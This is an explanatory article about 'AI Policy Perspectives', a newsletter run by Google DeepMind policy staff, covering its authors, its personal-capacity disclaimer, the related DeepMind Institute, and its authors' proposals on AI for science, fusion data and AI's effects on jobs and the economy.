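# AI Policy Perspectives: the Substack run by members of Google DeepMind's policy team

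## What is AI Policy Perspectives, and who writes it?

AI Policy Perspectives is a free newsletter about AI policy and governance. Members of the policy team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research laboratory, run it and write for it alongside outside contributors. It appears on Substack, which emails posts to subscribers and keeps them on a public website. All the contributors write in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

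Google DeepMind, which employs the newsletter's organisers, is one of a handful of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It describes itself as a single team made from two earlier laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which Google merged in 2023. It is working towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The organisers therefore work on policy for a company that governments are trying to regulate, and also publish their own opinions on what governments should do.

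Reletter's directory entry for *AI Policy Perspectives*, from June 2026, lists 88 issues, none behind a paywall, and a weekly schedule. The latest posts fit that schedule, having come out seven, thirteen and twenty days earlier, with two more about a month earlier. The start date is less certain. Reletter gives it as "3 years ago", which suggests 2023, but the figure is rounded. At one issue a week, 88 issues would take about twenty months, which would put the first in autumn 2024. A newsletter that began in mid-2023 would have averaged one issue about every twelve days. It could have started then and published less often at first, so the figures support only a start in 2023 or 2024. Reletter names no founder.

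### The authors

Reletter lists seven people as authors, with short descriptions from their profiles. Conor Griffin does AI policy research at Google DeepMind. Don Wallace works there on "policy development & strategy", and Tom Rachman is an AI policy writer at the company. Julian Jacobs is a researcher at Google DeepMind and a doctoral student at Oxford who writes about AI and society. Séb Krier jokes about being "in house jester at DeepMind" and offering "half-baked thoughts". Theo Brown lists only interests (fusion, AI, human flourishing), and Julia Haas has no description.

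Five of the seven people listed name DeepMind in their profiles, and three of them describe their work there as policy work. None of the seven states an affiliation with a rival laboratory, a government or a campaign group. The Substack also includes outside contributors, but its regular authors are mostly colleagues.

### What it publishes

The most ambitious posts are long policy essays. *Science Needs AI Data Stocktakes* (Griffin, Wallace and Brown, 2026) opens with the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in Oxfordshire that ran for 40 years and left a mass of data that AI developers can barely use. The essay proposes interviewing the leading experts in a scientific field to learn where AI could help, what data is missing, and which fixes a government, company or philanthropist could fund and finish within one to two years. It then reports on such a stocktake for fusion, based on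 25 interviews, with eight recommendations and a closing list of six questions on which the experts disagreed. The essay summarises a 20-page report and is close to think-tank work. It is one of several posts on AI for science (the use of AI to speed up research, and the public policy meant to support it), as is "A new golden age of discovery".

Interview-based pieces are shorter and rely on the interviewee's expertise. "AI for Criminals", from May 2026, features Ardi Janjeva. CREST, a research centre on security threats, lists Janjeva as a senior research associate at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. The piece opens with telegraph fraud in the nineteenth century and drug dealers' pagers in the twentieth before turning to AI.

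A third format is a monthly round-up of four new papers that the writers have seen people discussing. The fifth edition of "Four Interesting AI Safety & Responsibility Papers" came out in late May 2026, so the series began around January if it has kept to its schedule.

Some posts are lighter. "The World Cup & AI" appeared in June 2026, the week before the tournament began, and opens with the observation that moaning is part of being a fan. "Good Under the Hood?", from about a month earlier, is more serious than that but lighter than the policy essays. It begins with the futurists who imagined inventors fitting moral rules into thinking machines, then moves on to large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Several of these pieces start with history. They are clearly meant for people who do not read AI policy for a living.

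The newsletter's interest in science shows in its recommendations as well as its essays. In April 2025 it recommended four other Substacks, according to Sidestack's *AI Policy Perspectives*, another directory entry. Two of them, The Century of Biology and Owl Posting, are about biology. The other two, The Algorithmic Bridge and The Gradient, cover AI more generally.

### Writing in a personal capacity

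The newsletter's description of itself has changed. In April 2025, Sidestack recorded a description of the newsletter as "organised by members of Google DeepMind's policy team in a personal capacity". By July 2025, the organisers had added that "a range of people" contributed, and the personal-capacity condition applied to everyone. The June 2026 version on Reletter mentions contributions from "a range of thinkers", still "all in a personal capacity", and omits Google DeepMind.

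Somebody who saw only the June 2026 description would not learn who runs the newsletter, which the April 2025 description stated. The change probably means little, because a directory reproduces only a line or two of description and the organisers may well say more about themselves elsewhere. The author profiles in the same Reletter entry also name the company repeatedly, so nobody was hiding the connection.

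Writing personally mainly gives the authors room to be tentative. A company's published position commits the company, and lobbyists, regulators and competitors will quote it back. An employee writing personally can try out an idea before the company has a view, disagree with a colleague in public, or change course a few months later. The fusion essay shows some of this freedom. Griffin and colleagues leave open whether Britain should rejoin ITER, the international fusion project it left after Brexit, and whether the government should charge companies for fusion data. They also remark that many fusion companies keep their own data closed. None of this is very controversial, but a corporate policy paper would more often pick a side or drop the question.

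There are still good reasons to discount the condition, even if everyone is acting in good faith. One is that the writers' jobs overlap with their subject. *Google DeepMind’s vision* (2024), a podcast from the consultancy Analysys Mason, introduced Jennifer Beroshi as the company's Head of Policy Strategy and Development. Wallace describes his work in almost the same words. If the titles mean what they appear to mean, Wallace helps develop the company's policy and also writes independently about policy, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep his thinking in one role separate from the other.

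The choice of subjects is a subtler problem. Griffin and colleagues limited their stocktake to magnetic confinement, which uses powerful magnets to hold the superheated fuel in place, and set aside the rival approach, which uses lasers. Their stated reasons are that Britain's planned fusion plant uses magnetic confinement, as do the country's leading fusion start-up and Google DeepMind's own fusion team. The first two reasons would be enough without the third, which they disclose openly. The data they want released would help university groups and competing firms, but it would also help a laboratory with a fusion team. Policy researchers at a company without such a team might never have picked fusion as the test case. A disclaimer about the opinions in an essay doesn't help readers identify topics its author overlooked or decided against.

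The same essay shows how easily the condition gets lost. Reletter lists it as a newsletter issue, but Google DeepMind also published it on its own website, dated April 2026. In the acknowledgements there, the authors accept responsibility for all mistakes and state that no expert spoke to them on behalf of an organisation, but they don't say the same about themselves. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) described the essay as "Google DeepMind's new essay" and mentioned neither the newsletter nor the three authors. That is a fair reading of something on a company's website, but the newsletter's subscribers received the same essay as its authors' personal views.

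UKAEA's notice is the best available sign that the newsletter's work reaches people who could act on it. But UKAEA is not a neutral reviewer, because it holds much of the data in question and several of the recommendations would bring money or attention to its projects. There is little other evidence of how the newsletter has been received. Reletter shows subscriber numbers only to paying customers. The counters beside the five latest posts, which probably record likes, ranged from 9 to 19 in June 2026, but such counts are a poor guide to who reads a policy newsletter.

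### The company's other outlets

AI Policy Perspectives is easy to confuse with Google's *Our views on AI Policy*, a page that invites visitors to read about "Google's AI policy perspectives and priorities". Unlike the newsletter, that page gives the company's official views. Google also writes as "we" on its public policy site, where it sets out core principles to guide policy and a four-phase process for developing AI responsibly.

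Google DeepMind's policy work feeds directly into these documents. Google's *A pragmatic approach to AI governance in America* argues that the national security risks of frontier AI should be treated separately from the economic and social effects of AI in wide use, with different rules for each. It credits governance work at Google DeepMind, including lessons from the Frontier Safety Framework, the laboratory's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Owen Larter, Google DeepMind's Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, discussed the company's approach to frontier governance on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Larter, 2026). Larter is not among the newsletter's seven listed authors.

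The outlet most like the newsletter is the much newer DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI and its effects on society that Google DeepMind launched on 16 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that it has three directors: Shane Legg, co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind, who is also the managing editor; Demis Hassabis, the laboratory's co-founder and chair; and James Manyika, Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, said the institute aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public and show a diversity of perspectives. The directors justified the institute in the launch essay by arguing that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on how to handle AGI. They added that contributors from Google,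 Google DeepMind and the wider research community "will not always agree" and will probably change their minds.

The directors also define AGI more strictly than most people do, as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain rather than one that can do most cognitive tasks. They wrote that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps to close soon. Constantin noted that Legg had told the *Financial Times* it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

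Like the newsletter, the DeepMind Institute separates its authors' views from the company's. It calls its essays "conversation starters" that reflect each author's ideas and "should not be read as Google's official view". But its authors are more senior. One of the first essays, a proposal for testing the capabilities of frontier models, is by Hassabis, who had already posted it on X. Such a disclaimer is easy to believe on a policy researcher's post. Hassabis, however, chairs a frontier AI laboratory and has more say than almost anyone over what it does next, so on his essay about how to govern frontier AI, the disclaimer can only mean that Google has not formally adopted the proposal.

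The two outlets also differ in scope. The Institute is devoted to AGI, and its first essays cover economic policy, a revived utopianism, Hassabis's testing proposal and the monitoring of AI systems' written reasoning. The newsletter covers a wider range of subjects, including fusion data, crime and football. The Institute's home page does not mention the newsletter, but the two share at least one writer, Julian Jacobs, who wrote the Institute's "Economic policy for AGI" with Alex Imas. That essay evaluates eleven policies for managing economic disruption from AI and was published under the Institute's name and disclaimer.

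## What do its authors want governments to do about AI and science?

In the Substack's main statement on science, *A new golden age of discovery* (November 2024), Griffin, Wallace and colleagues argue that any government should make AI-assisted research a top priority, and that no country yet had a comprehensive strategy in place. Google DeepMind also published the essay on its own website under the same title. The authors write in the company's voice, with phrases such as "our AlphaFold 2 system" and "our CEO", although they state in the acknowledgements that all views are theirs alone.

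The authors start by noting that the US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, yet productivity growth has slowed in much of the world. They blame scale and complexity. Researchers have to master an ever-larger literature before they can add to it, and the experiments they want to run keep getting harder. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks to find patterns in data, suits problems of that kind. But the authors also mention another cause, the pressure to publish, which pushes researchers towards safe and crowded topics. If that pressure matters more than complexity, tools that make papers quicker to write could make things worse.

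### Where AI could help

Griffin and colleagues identify five bottlenecks. One is keeping up with the literature. A Google DeepMind team used Gemini, Google's large language model, to find and extract specific data from the most relevant of 200,000 papers within a day. The essay gives no error rate, so the example shows speed more than usefulness. Another bottleneck is a lack of well-labelled data. At least a third of microbial proteins have no reliable description of what they do. In 2022, the company's researchers used AI to predict protein functions, which led to new entries in three public databases.

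AI can also help scientists choose which experiments to run first, though it doesn't replace the experiments. The average person has more than 9,000 missense variants, which are changes to a single letter of DNA. Most do no harm, but some contribute to diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and a laboratory test often covers only one protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense model classified 57% of the 71 million possible variants as likely benign and 32% as likely pathogenic. Human experts had confirmed only about 0.1%, according to a chart in the PDF edition by Griffin and colleagues.

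Weather forecasting is the best example of modelling a complex system. In 2023 Google DeepMind released a model that forecasts up to ten days ahead, faster and more accurately than traditional methods. Its model later predicted, seven days in advance, that Hurricane Beryl would reach Texas, while conventional models predicted it would hit Mexico until three days before landfall. One storm is weak evidence, but the team also tested its forecasts on more than 1,300 metrics.

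The remaining bottleneck is that some problems have a huge number of possible answers. A protein with 400 amino acids, each one of 20 standard types, has 20^400 possible sequences, a number with 521 digits. AI can propose promising candidates for another method to check. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked this way when they solved four of six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

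### What a project needs

The authors interviewed more than two dozen experts, many of them working on Google DeepMind's own projects, and used the interviews to identify nine ingredients of a successful AI-for-science project: the choice of problem, evaluation, computing power, data, organisational design, interdisciplinary work, adoption, partnerships and safety.

A good problem for AI has a huge range of possible solutions, plenty of data and a clear measure of success. It should also yield intermediate results, because a team that picks too hard a problem can't tell whether it is improving. The measure of success is easy to get wrong. Google DeepMind's weather team found that a model could score well by predicting rain vaguely over a large area, because standard metrics penalize a precise forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place. The authors' gold standard for evaluation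 is CASP, a contest run since 1994 in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet released. On computing power, they note that some of the best protein-design models are small, and they want governments to pay for engineers as well as chips.

Much of the rest concerns people. Yannis Assael, one of the leaders of Ithaca, a project that used AI to restore damaged Greek inscriptions, had to learn about ancient inscriptions, and the project's classicists had to learn how the model worked. The AlphaFold 2 team focused on the problem rather than on who would be an author. Organisations have to balance freedom with direction, so Google DeepMind's projects alternate between open exploration and faster engineering. Partners should agree early who owns the results and whether to publish them.

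Scientists have to be able to use a model and know when to trust it. The AlphaFold team worked with EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, on a free database of predicted protein structures, and gave users measures of the model's confidence. The authors want safety assessments to count benefits as well as harms. They also favour testing what a model enables people to do, because it is hard to specify in advance which scientific knowledge is dangerous.

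### Five risks

Griffin and colleagues discuss five risks and believe AI will benefit science on each. Their best answer is to the worry that AI will weaken scientific understanding. Scientists surveyed by the journal *Nature* ranked reliance on pattern-matching at the expense of deeper understanding as the biggest risk of using AI. Griffin and colleagues reply that an opaque model can still lead to research that people then understand. For example, AlphaFold's predictions let biologists search for proteins by shape as well as by sequence. One group used this to find an ancient member of the Cas13 protein family that may help with editing RNA, and the discovery overturned assumptions about how the family evolved.

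On creativity, the authors worry that models smooth over the anomalies scientists tend to pursue, and that researchers who ask the same model will get similar ideas. They recommend continuing to fund exploratory research and work that uses no AI, and having scientists tune models to give more personal suggestions. They acknowledge that, when they wrote, no AI system had invented an entirely new theory. They are also less confident about equity. Cheap access to models could help poorer laboratories, but AI's workforce is less representative than those of many other sciences, and genetic studies rely heavily on people of European ancestry. The authors call for long-term investment in infrastructure and education where these are most lacking.

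Their answer on AI's environmental impact is weaker. They cite a 2021 estimate that large data centres produced 0.1–0.2% of global emissions, and argue that AI's applications will matter much more than the electricity it uses. Elsewhere in the essay, they observe that AI's proponents tend to stress benefits that are larger but less immediate and less clear, and they do the same here.

Griffin and colleagues list invented citations and a possible flood of poor papers as risks to reliability. They propose checklists for researchers, models that ground their claims in trusted sources, and AI tools that detect fraudulent images. In May 2025 they removed their essay's reference to a discredited study of AI in materials science and admitted that they had missed the warning signs. The PDF edition still has a link that appears to lead to that study.

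### The four requests

Griffin and colleagues make some conventional requests, such as more research funding and better support for start-ups. They also make four proposals that are more ambitious.

Under one proposal, governments, AI laboratories and funders would invite scientists to nominate the most important problems suited to AI, and a new global fund would pay for work on them. The proposal is named after David Hilbert, who in 1900 published 23 unsolved problems that shaped twentieth-century mathematics. For each problem, scientists would have to identify the missing data and a way to measure progress. The authors want every postgraduate science student to have access to an introductory course on AI, as many already do for statistics. They also want governments to find out quickly who uses AI well in science and what stops everybody else, and to experiment with new kinds of research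 institution.

The authors have since developed their proposal on data further than any other. They want an international network of "AI for Science Data Observatories", with long-term funding, to run quick surveys of the data in each field. Governments would then make named organisations responsible for acting on the findings. Publicly funded researchers would have to deposit the results of important laboratory experiments, many of which laboratories now discard.

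### The Protein Data Bank and other fields

AlphaFold 2 shows why the authors care so much about data. The system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures from about 50 years of experiments. The archive now holds more than 200,000 structures, somewhat more than when AlphaFold 2 was trained. Griffin and colleagues estimate that determining one structure by X-ray crystallography costs around $100,000, depending on the protein. At that price, 200,000 structures would cost about $20 billion. Biologists did most of this laboratory work for reasons unrelated to AI.

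The archive is also unusually clean. Journals refuse to publish a new structure until researchers deposit it, and professional curators set standards for the data. CASP added a fair test, so everybody could see whether a new method worked. A government that wanted another AlphaFold would need a field with most of these advantages, and the two essays suggest that few such fields exist.

| Field | Data resource | How it compares with the Protein Data Bank |
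|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequences | Sequence Read Archive | Many researchers must deposit data, but standards vary and users often have to reprocess it |
| Genetic variants | gnomAD | Grew from the efforts of one researcher and colleagues; AlphaMissense drew on it |
| Materials | Materials Project | Government-launched; includes predicted materials as well as known ones |
| Biodiversity | Several leading datasets | Restrictive licences limit their use |
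| Fusion | Archives of individual reactors | Mostly raw data, in differing formats, with little open access |

Materials science probably comes closest. Google DeepMind's GNoME system used the Materials Project to predict 2.2 million new crystals. Simulations suggest that 380,000 of them are stable, but these are still only candidates.

### From observatories to stocktakes

In the 2026 fusion essay, Griffin and colleagues tried out the survey they had proposed, calling it an "AI data stocktake". They ran it themselves and hope to support others. They do not mention the observatories or say who should run the next stocktake. For the projects that come out of it, they suggest a mix of government departments, research funders, public laboratories, companies, universities and philanthropies.

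The Joint European Torus (JET) at Culham is a good place to start because its data exists and the public has already paid for it. JET set an energy record in its final experiments in 2023. Most of its data is raw, though, and many of the insights that would explain it are in scientists' logbooks. Three organisations ran different parts of the project, and all three might have to agree to release the data. One interviewee called it a "stranded asset". ITER's *Fusion future* quotes a specialist in the field who says researchers must do "data archaeology" to use old archives such as JET's.

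Better data would help in several ways. A detailed simulation of the superheated fuel, or plasma, can take weeks on a supercomputer. Researchers can run the simulation many times with different inputs, then train an AI model, called a surrogate, to predict its results at a fraction of the time and cost. AI can also predict the disruptions that end experiments and damage reactors. It already does this well on past experiments, but researchers have not yet solved the problem of spotting a disruption on a more powerful machine in time to stop it.

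Griffin and colleagues make eight specific recommendations. They want at least 30% of JET's experimental data made open by 2028, and at least five data engineers to spend two years on open data from Culham's newer reactors. They propose a competition to predict disruptions, AI tools for labelling experimental data, modernised simulation codes and a new set of surrogate models. They also want experts to watch AI agents run a difficult simulation code and correct them, to record know-how that nobody has written down. The last recommendation is a test of how well language models understand fusion.

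This is easy to try in a small field with about ten leading facilities. The authors admit that genomics, weather forecasting and food security look quite different and would need careful thought. Some of their interviewees also doubted that old data was worth the expense, and would rather spend the money on making future experiments ready for AI.

### What Google asks for officially

Google set out its official position three months after the 2024 essay, in *A Policy Framework for Building the Future of Science with AI* (2025), which says its recommendations build on that essay. Both documents call for open data from publicly funded research, public challenges on important problems, AI training for scientists and more money for creating datasets. Google also wants governments to list the priority areas where scientists lack data, which is close to a stocktake.

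In the official paper, *AI and the future of scientific leadership*, Walker and Manyika request three legal changes that the 2024 essay does not include. Google wants copyright law to treat training AI models on published material as a fair or permitted use, privacy rules to focus on what models produce instead of what goes into them, and data to move freely across borders. Walker and Manyika present these changes as support for innovation. Scientists would benefit from being able to mine the literature, and so would companies that train commercial models on published text.

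The essays give more detail than Google does on how to carry out their proposals. Google recommends national centres that would share data, models and computing power. The fusion essay names the government department whose open-data policy needs clarifying, and the 2024 essay proposes making a particular organisation accountable for each stocktake's results. The essays also discuss risks to science itself at greater length, and recommend that governments check whether AI is actually harming creativity and reliability.

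### Are the barriers mainly social?

Even if science needs better data, the shortage may be a symptom of other problems. Universities reward papers, so scientists have little reason to spend a year cleaning a dataset. AI researchers and scientists in other fields often want different things from a collaboration, and publicity about autonomous "AI scientists" draws attention away from the people who maintain databases. If these are the main obstacles, changing how universities hire and promote will achieve more than funding a list of datasets.

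The authors accept much of this. In 2024 they criticised the pressure to publish and asked for better incentives for data curators and new careers for people who work between disciplines. In the fusion essay, Griffin and colleagues sort the underlying problems into three "debts": technical, bureaucratic, and human and cultural. The last two are clearly institutional. Scientists move on to the next experiment instead of validating old results, and some fear criticism if they release imperfect data. Even the technical debt arose partly because laboratories prioritised the machines and underfunded data curation.

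Their recommendations deal less with institutions than their diagnosis does. They say a stocktake should record structural problems, such as the shortage of engineers, but concentrate on quick, fundable projects. Many interviewees thought that the embargoes scientists place on their own data had become too long, yet no recommendation would shorten them. The focus on quick projects is defensible, since a funder can pay for five engineers next year but cannot reform academic careers by then. However, a government could carry out most of the eight recommendations without changing the habits that made them necessary.

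Other critics worry about the pace of adoption. Aiken et al. (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want the scientific community to take "a more deliberative approach" to AI instead of adopting it piecemeal. At a workshop the centre helped run in 2025, researchers who used AI for coding and drafting wondered how outsourcing their reasoning might affect them. The 2024 essay also warns about questionable early uses, but its training proposal makes "mass uptake" a near-term priority.

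### How the 2024 essay looks in 2026

Governments have moved in the direction the authors wanted. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, published in late 2025, cites the 2024 essay in a footnote, with Google DeepMind as the author. Daws (2026) reported in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research* that 17 countries had endorsed a "Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science" covering data access, computing and research integrity. The footnote shows that British officials knew of the essay, but the Kyoto Vision's resemblance to the essay's title is not evidence of influence.

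The authors were too cautious about mathematics. They wrote that AI systems still struggled with deeper creativity and reasoning, and that further breakthroughs were needed. Two years later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, although a mathematician working on the same problem disputes the credit.

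The essay's reasoning has held up better than its forecast. Mathematics is the kind of problem the authors recommended, because it has an enormous number of possible proofs and a strict test of which are right. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The authors had cited Lean, which the programmer Leonardo de Moura started, as an example of valuable infrastructure that no government had planned.

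Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, and the flood of papers has reached them. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv, the main site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

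The 2024 essay anticipated poor papers, but it proposed ways to produce or check individual papers. These do little to help moderators of sites that host papers when submissions double. The essay also praised rules that require researchers to post publicly funded work on such sites. Those rules may still be good policy, but they add to the moderators' workload.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why faster writing has not brought faster discovery. They surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and spending most of that time on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check AI's output. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google employees led the study, including Mateos-Garcia, a co-author of the 2024 essay. Because Google sells AI,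 however, it has little reason to exaggerate the backlog.

The study supplies some of the evidence that the 2024 essay asked governments to collect. It also points to a gap in the essay's four requests, none of which is specifically for more laboratory capacity. Kohli, another of the essay's co-authors, has since written about AI agents that generate new hypotheses on their own. Such agents would add to the backlog unless laboratories could test more ideas.

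## What do its authors say about AI's effects on work and the economy?

The most detailed work on jobs by any of the newsletter's authors seems to have appeared elsewhere. None of the five latest issues that Reletter listed in June 2026 was about work or wages. An earlier post, "Coasean bargaining at scale" (2025), does have an economic theme. *Agentic Inequality* (2025), a paper on unequal access to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), cites it. The post's title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle many disputes over things like noise and pollution by bargaining, if bargaining cost them nothing. The connection is presumably that AI agents would make bargaining much cheaper by negotiating for people.

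Julian Jacobs, one of the newsletter's listed authors, has written about economic policy with Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics. He has also surveyed workers about what they get from their jobs. Neither piece states the position of the newsletter or the company.

### Economic policy for AGI

*Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay by Jacobs and Imas (2026) for the DeepMind Institute, starts from the premise that societies already have the tools to shape AI's effects on the economy. Jacobs later cited the essay when warning that AI could replace workers in kinds of work that earlier automation had not reached.

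Jacobs and Imas apply four tests to their eleven policies: whether a policy protects people's welfare and makes them more resilient, whether it leaves them with agency and democratic power, whether it is feasible, and whether it holds up across different scenarios for AI. These tests can conflict. Retraining, for example, is easy to introduce but would help little if there were few jobs to retrain for. A state that supported everybody from a central fund might protect their welfare but reduce their agency, because they would depend on whoever controlled the fund.

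The economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) also concluded that policies robust to different scenarios would be especially valuable. They analysed long-term scenarios for the United States that combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for owners of capital. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, gives similar advice and suggests improving data collection and piloting wage insurance and applied training. Agreeing on a specific policy is harder than agreeing on this principle, since a policy that works in the worst scenario may look very expensive in the mildest one.

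A separate Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, recommends a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. It covers 24 interventions and scenarios ranging from mild disruption to a theoretical economy that no longer needs human labour. An automated system of several AI agents evaluated the options. Such a system can compare many policies quickly, but it is hard to know how well it judges what voters would accept or what a tax office could run. Jacobs and Imas, whose piece has the same title, assessed a shorter list and do not necessarily endorse this strategy.

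### How a negative income tax would work

Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose earnings are low and reduces the payment gradually as they earn more. If G is the amount paid to somebody with no earnings, t is the rate at which the payment shrinks, and E is earnings, then:

payment = G − t × E

Suppose the government set G at £12,000 and t at 50% (invented figures, ignoring other taxes and benefits). Someone with no earnings would receive £12,000. Someone earning £16,000 would receive £4,000, for a total of £20,000, and the payments would stop at earnings of £24,000. A worker who lost a £30,000 job to AI and found another at £16,000 would therefore recover £4,000 of the £14,000 loss.

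The policy suits an uncertain future because the payment depends only on income, so officials would not have to decide whether AI, a recession or a bad manager caused someone to lose their job. Payments would rise without a new law if AI displaced many people, and the scheme would cost little more than before if it displaced few.

That automatic rise is also the main difficulty. In a severe disruption, the cost would rise just as revenue from taxes on wages fell, so the government would have to raise more from profits or other capital income. It would also have to trade generosity against incentives. At a rate of 50%, people keep only half of each extra pound they earn. Cutting the rate to 25% would let them keep more, but payments would then continue up to earnings of £48,000 and the scheme would cost far more.

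### Would money be enough?

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, doubts that income alone would make up for a lost job. The research group More in Common, with support from Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India for the study. Jacobs grouped the workers in the survey by their main motivation and asked what they would do if they had a guaranteed income and no longer did their job.

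| Main motivation | Share of workers | What they would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The work itself (purpose, learning, contribution) | One third | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 79% would choose leisure or travel |
| Community | 23% | 51% would volunteer or care for others; 46% would pursue work-like activities |
| Status | 17% | 55% would start a business, seek another job or do other formal work |

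These motivations were spread fairly evenly across income levels and occupations. This matters for policy because it suggests that people outside well-paid professions would miss their work too.

Jacobs also asked people how much guaranteed income they would want to leave their jobs, in steps of ten percentage points up to 120% of their salary. A fifth would stay even at 120%, with little difference between low earners (21%) and high earners (22%). The median worker who valued the work itself wanted 80% of their salary to leave, compared with 70% for those motivated by pay. Those motivated by status wanted 60%, perhaps because they expected to look for status elsewhere.

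Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers, but might not be sufficient. The survey supports this for a sizable minority, but is at least partly evidence against it for the majority, since most people would leave their jobs in exchange for their full salary and the typical worker would accept less. The gap between workers who value the work itself and those motivated by pay also shrinks to about two percentage points after adjusting for income, occupation, country and other characteristics, or five to six after also accounting for people who refuse every offer.

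Hypothetical offers are a weak guide because choosing to leave a job is different from losing it to a machine, and retiring while your friends still work is different from living in a town where most people have lost their jobs. The amounts also differ. A worker on £30,000 would get £21,000 at 70% of salary, whereas the negative income tax in the example above would pay £12,000 to somebody with no earnings. Many people would find the money inadequate before they had reason to worry about meaning.

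Political scientists have struggled to explain why workers hurt by automation often turn to right-wing populist parties, many of which don't favour larger welfare payments. Jacobs thinks lost purpose and standing are part of the explanation. Workers motivated by pay were the most pessimistic overall about AI's political effects. But when people expected AI to damage jobs in their own industry, this pessimism rose most steeply among those with other motivations. This is a correlation, and people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI.

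### How quickly will jobs change?

James Manyika, the Google executive who helps direct the DeepMind Institute, says job losses will not keep him awake for the next decade. In a spring 2026 interview with Platformer, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he predicts that some jobs will decline, others will grow, and many more will change.

Manyika's argument depends on the difference between a task and a job. Nearly ten years ago, when he worked at the McKinsey Global Institute, its researchers estimated that AI could automate about half of tasks but only about a tenth of whole occupations. He says the share of tasks has since risen quickly, while the share of occupations has barely changed. By his account, AI could automate at least 90% of the tasks in fewer than 10% of occupations. He says the disagreement among labour economists is mostly about whether that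 share will be nearer 2% or 10% in the next decade.

One reason is that AI still can't do some tasks. Another is that tasks depend on one another, so the slowest limits how quickly the whole job gets done. For example, an insurance assessor might spend half of each case inspecting damage and half writing a report. If AI wrote the report instantly, the assessor could handle at most twice as many cases, because each inspection would take as long as before.

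The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because if the number of claims stayed the same, the insurer would need only half as many assessors, even though AI could not do anybody's whole job. The share of jobs lost could therefore exceed the share of occupations that AI can fully automate. Manyika partly addresses this by arguing that the world wants far more software than programmers have been able to write, so cheaper programming can lead to more work for them. He accepts that demand for some other services is limited, and that jobs in those areas are at greater risk.

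Manyika also offered to bet against anyone who predicts that AI will eliminate half of all jobs within two years. He would probably win, but the interviewer had asked him about different predictions. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft had said that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work within 18 months, which is a claim about what AI could do, not how many people employers would dismiss. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted very high unemployment.

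Manyika held much the same view before he joined Google in 2022, so it isn't simply the company's position. Google does benefit if people worry less about AI, and Manyika complains that talk of mass job losses frightens the public. He describes hearing two voices, an AI researcher who expects rapid change and a labour economist who doesn't.

Manyika's view and the Jacobs and Imas essay mostly concern different time spans. He discusses the next decade, while they plan for AGI under several scenarios, and their case doesn't depend on the worst one being likely. Their views would conflict if AGI arrived soon. Manyika and the Institute's other directors expect AI to overcome its remaining failures at basic tasks soon. If they are right, the tasks that AI can't do will protect fewer jobs, and his forecast would depend more on physical work, demand and how slowly organisations change. He notes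 that San Francisco has had driverless cars for three years while other cities have none.

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) explain the delay differently. They distinguish competence, or skill at individual tasks such as coding, from coordination, the ability of agents to work together. In a note about the essay, Imas argues that the economy looks almost unchanged because organisations, not single agents, compete in it.

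Coase argued that firms stop growing when organising work internally costs more than buying it from outside. AI agents that coordinated well enough could remove that limit and allow much larger firms. Imas and colleagues therefore agree with Manyika about the present but give less reason to expect a decade of gradual change. If change depends on a threshold, a long quiet period doesn't show that the next few years will also be quiet.

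### What the 2026 labour data show

The evidence so far fits Manyika's view of the whole economy better than his view of young workers. In July 2026 the economist Jed Kolko told EconoFact (2026) that workers affected by AI were mostly doing no worse than others. Studies of particular tasks found large productivity gains, but these were not yet visible across the labour market.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

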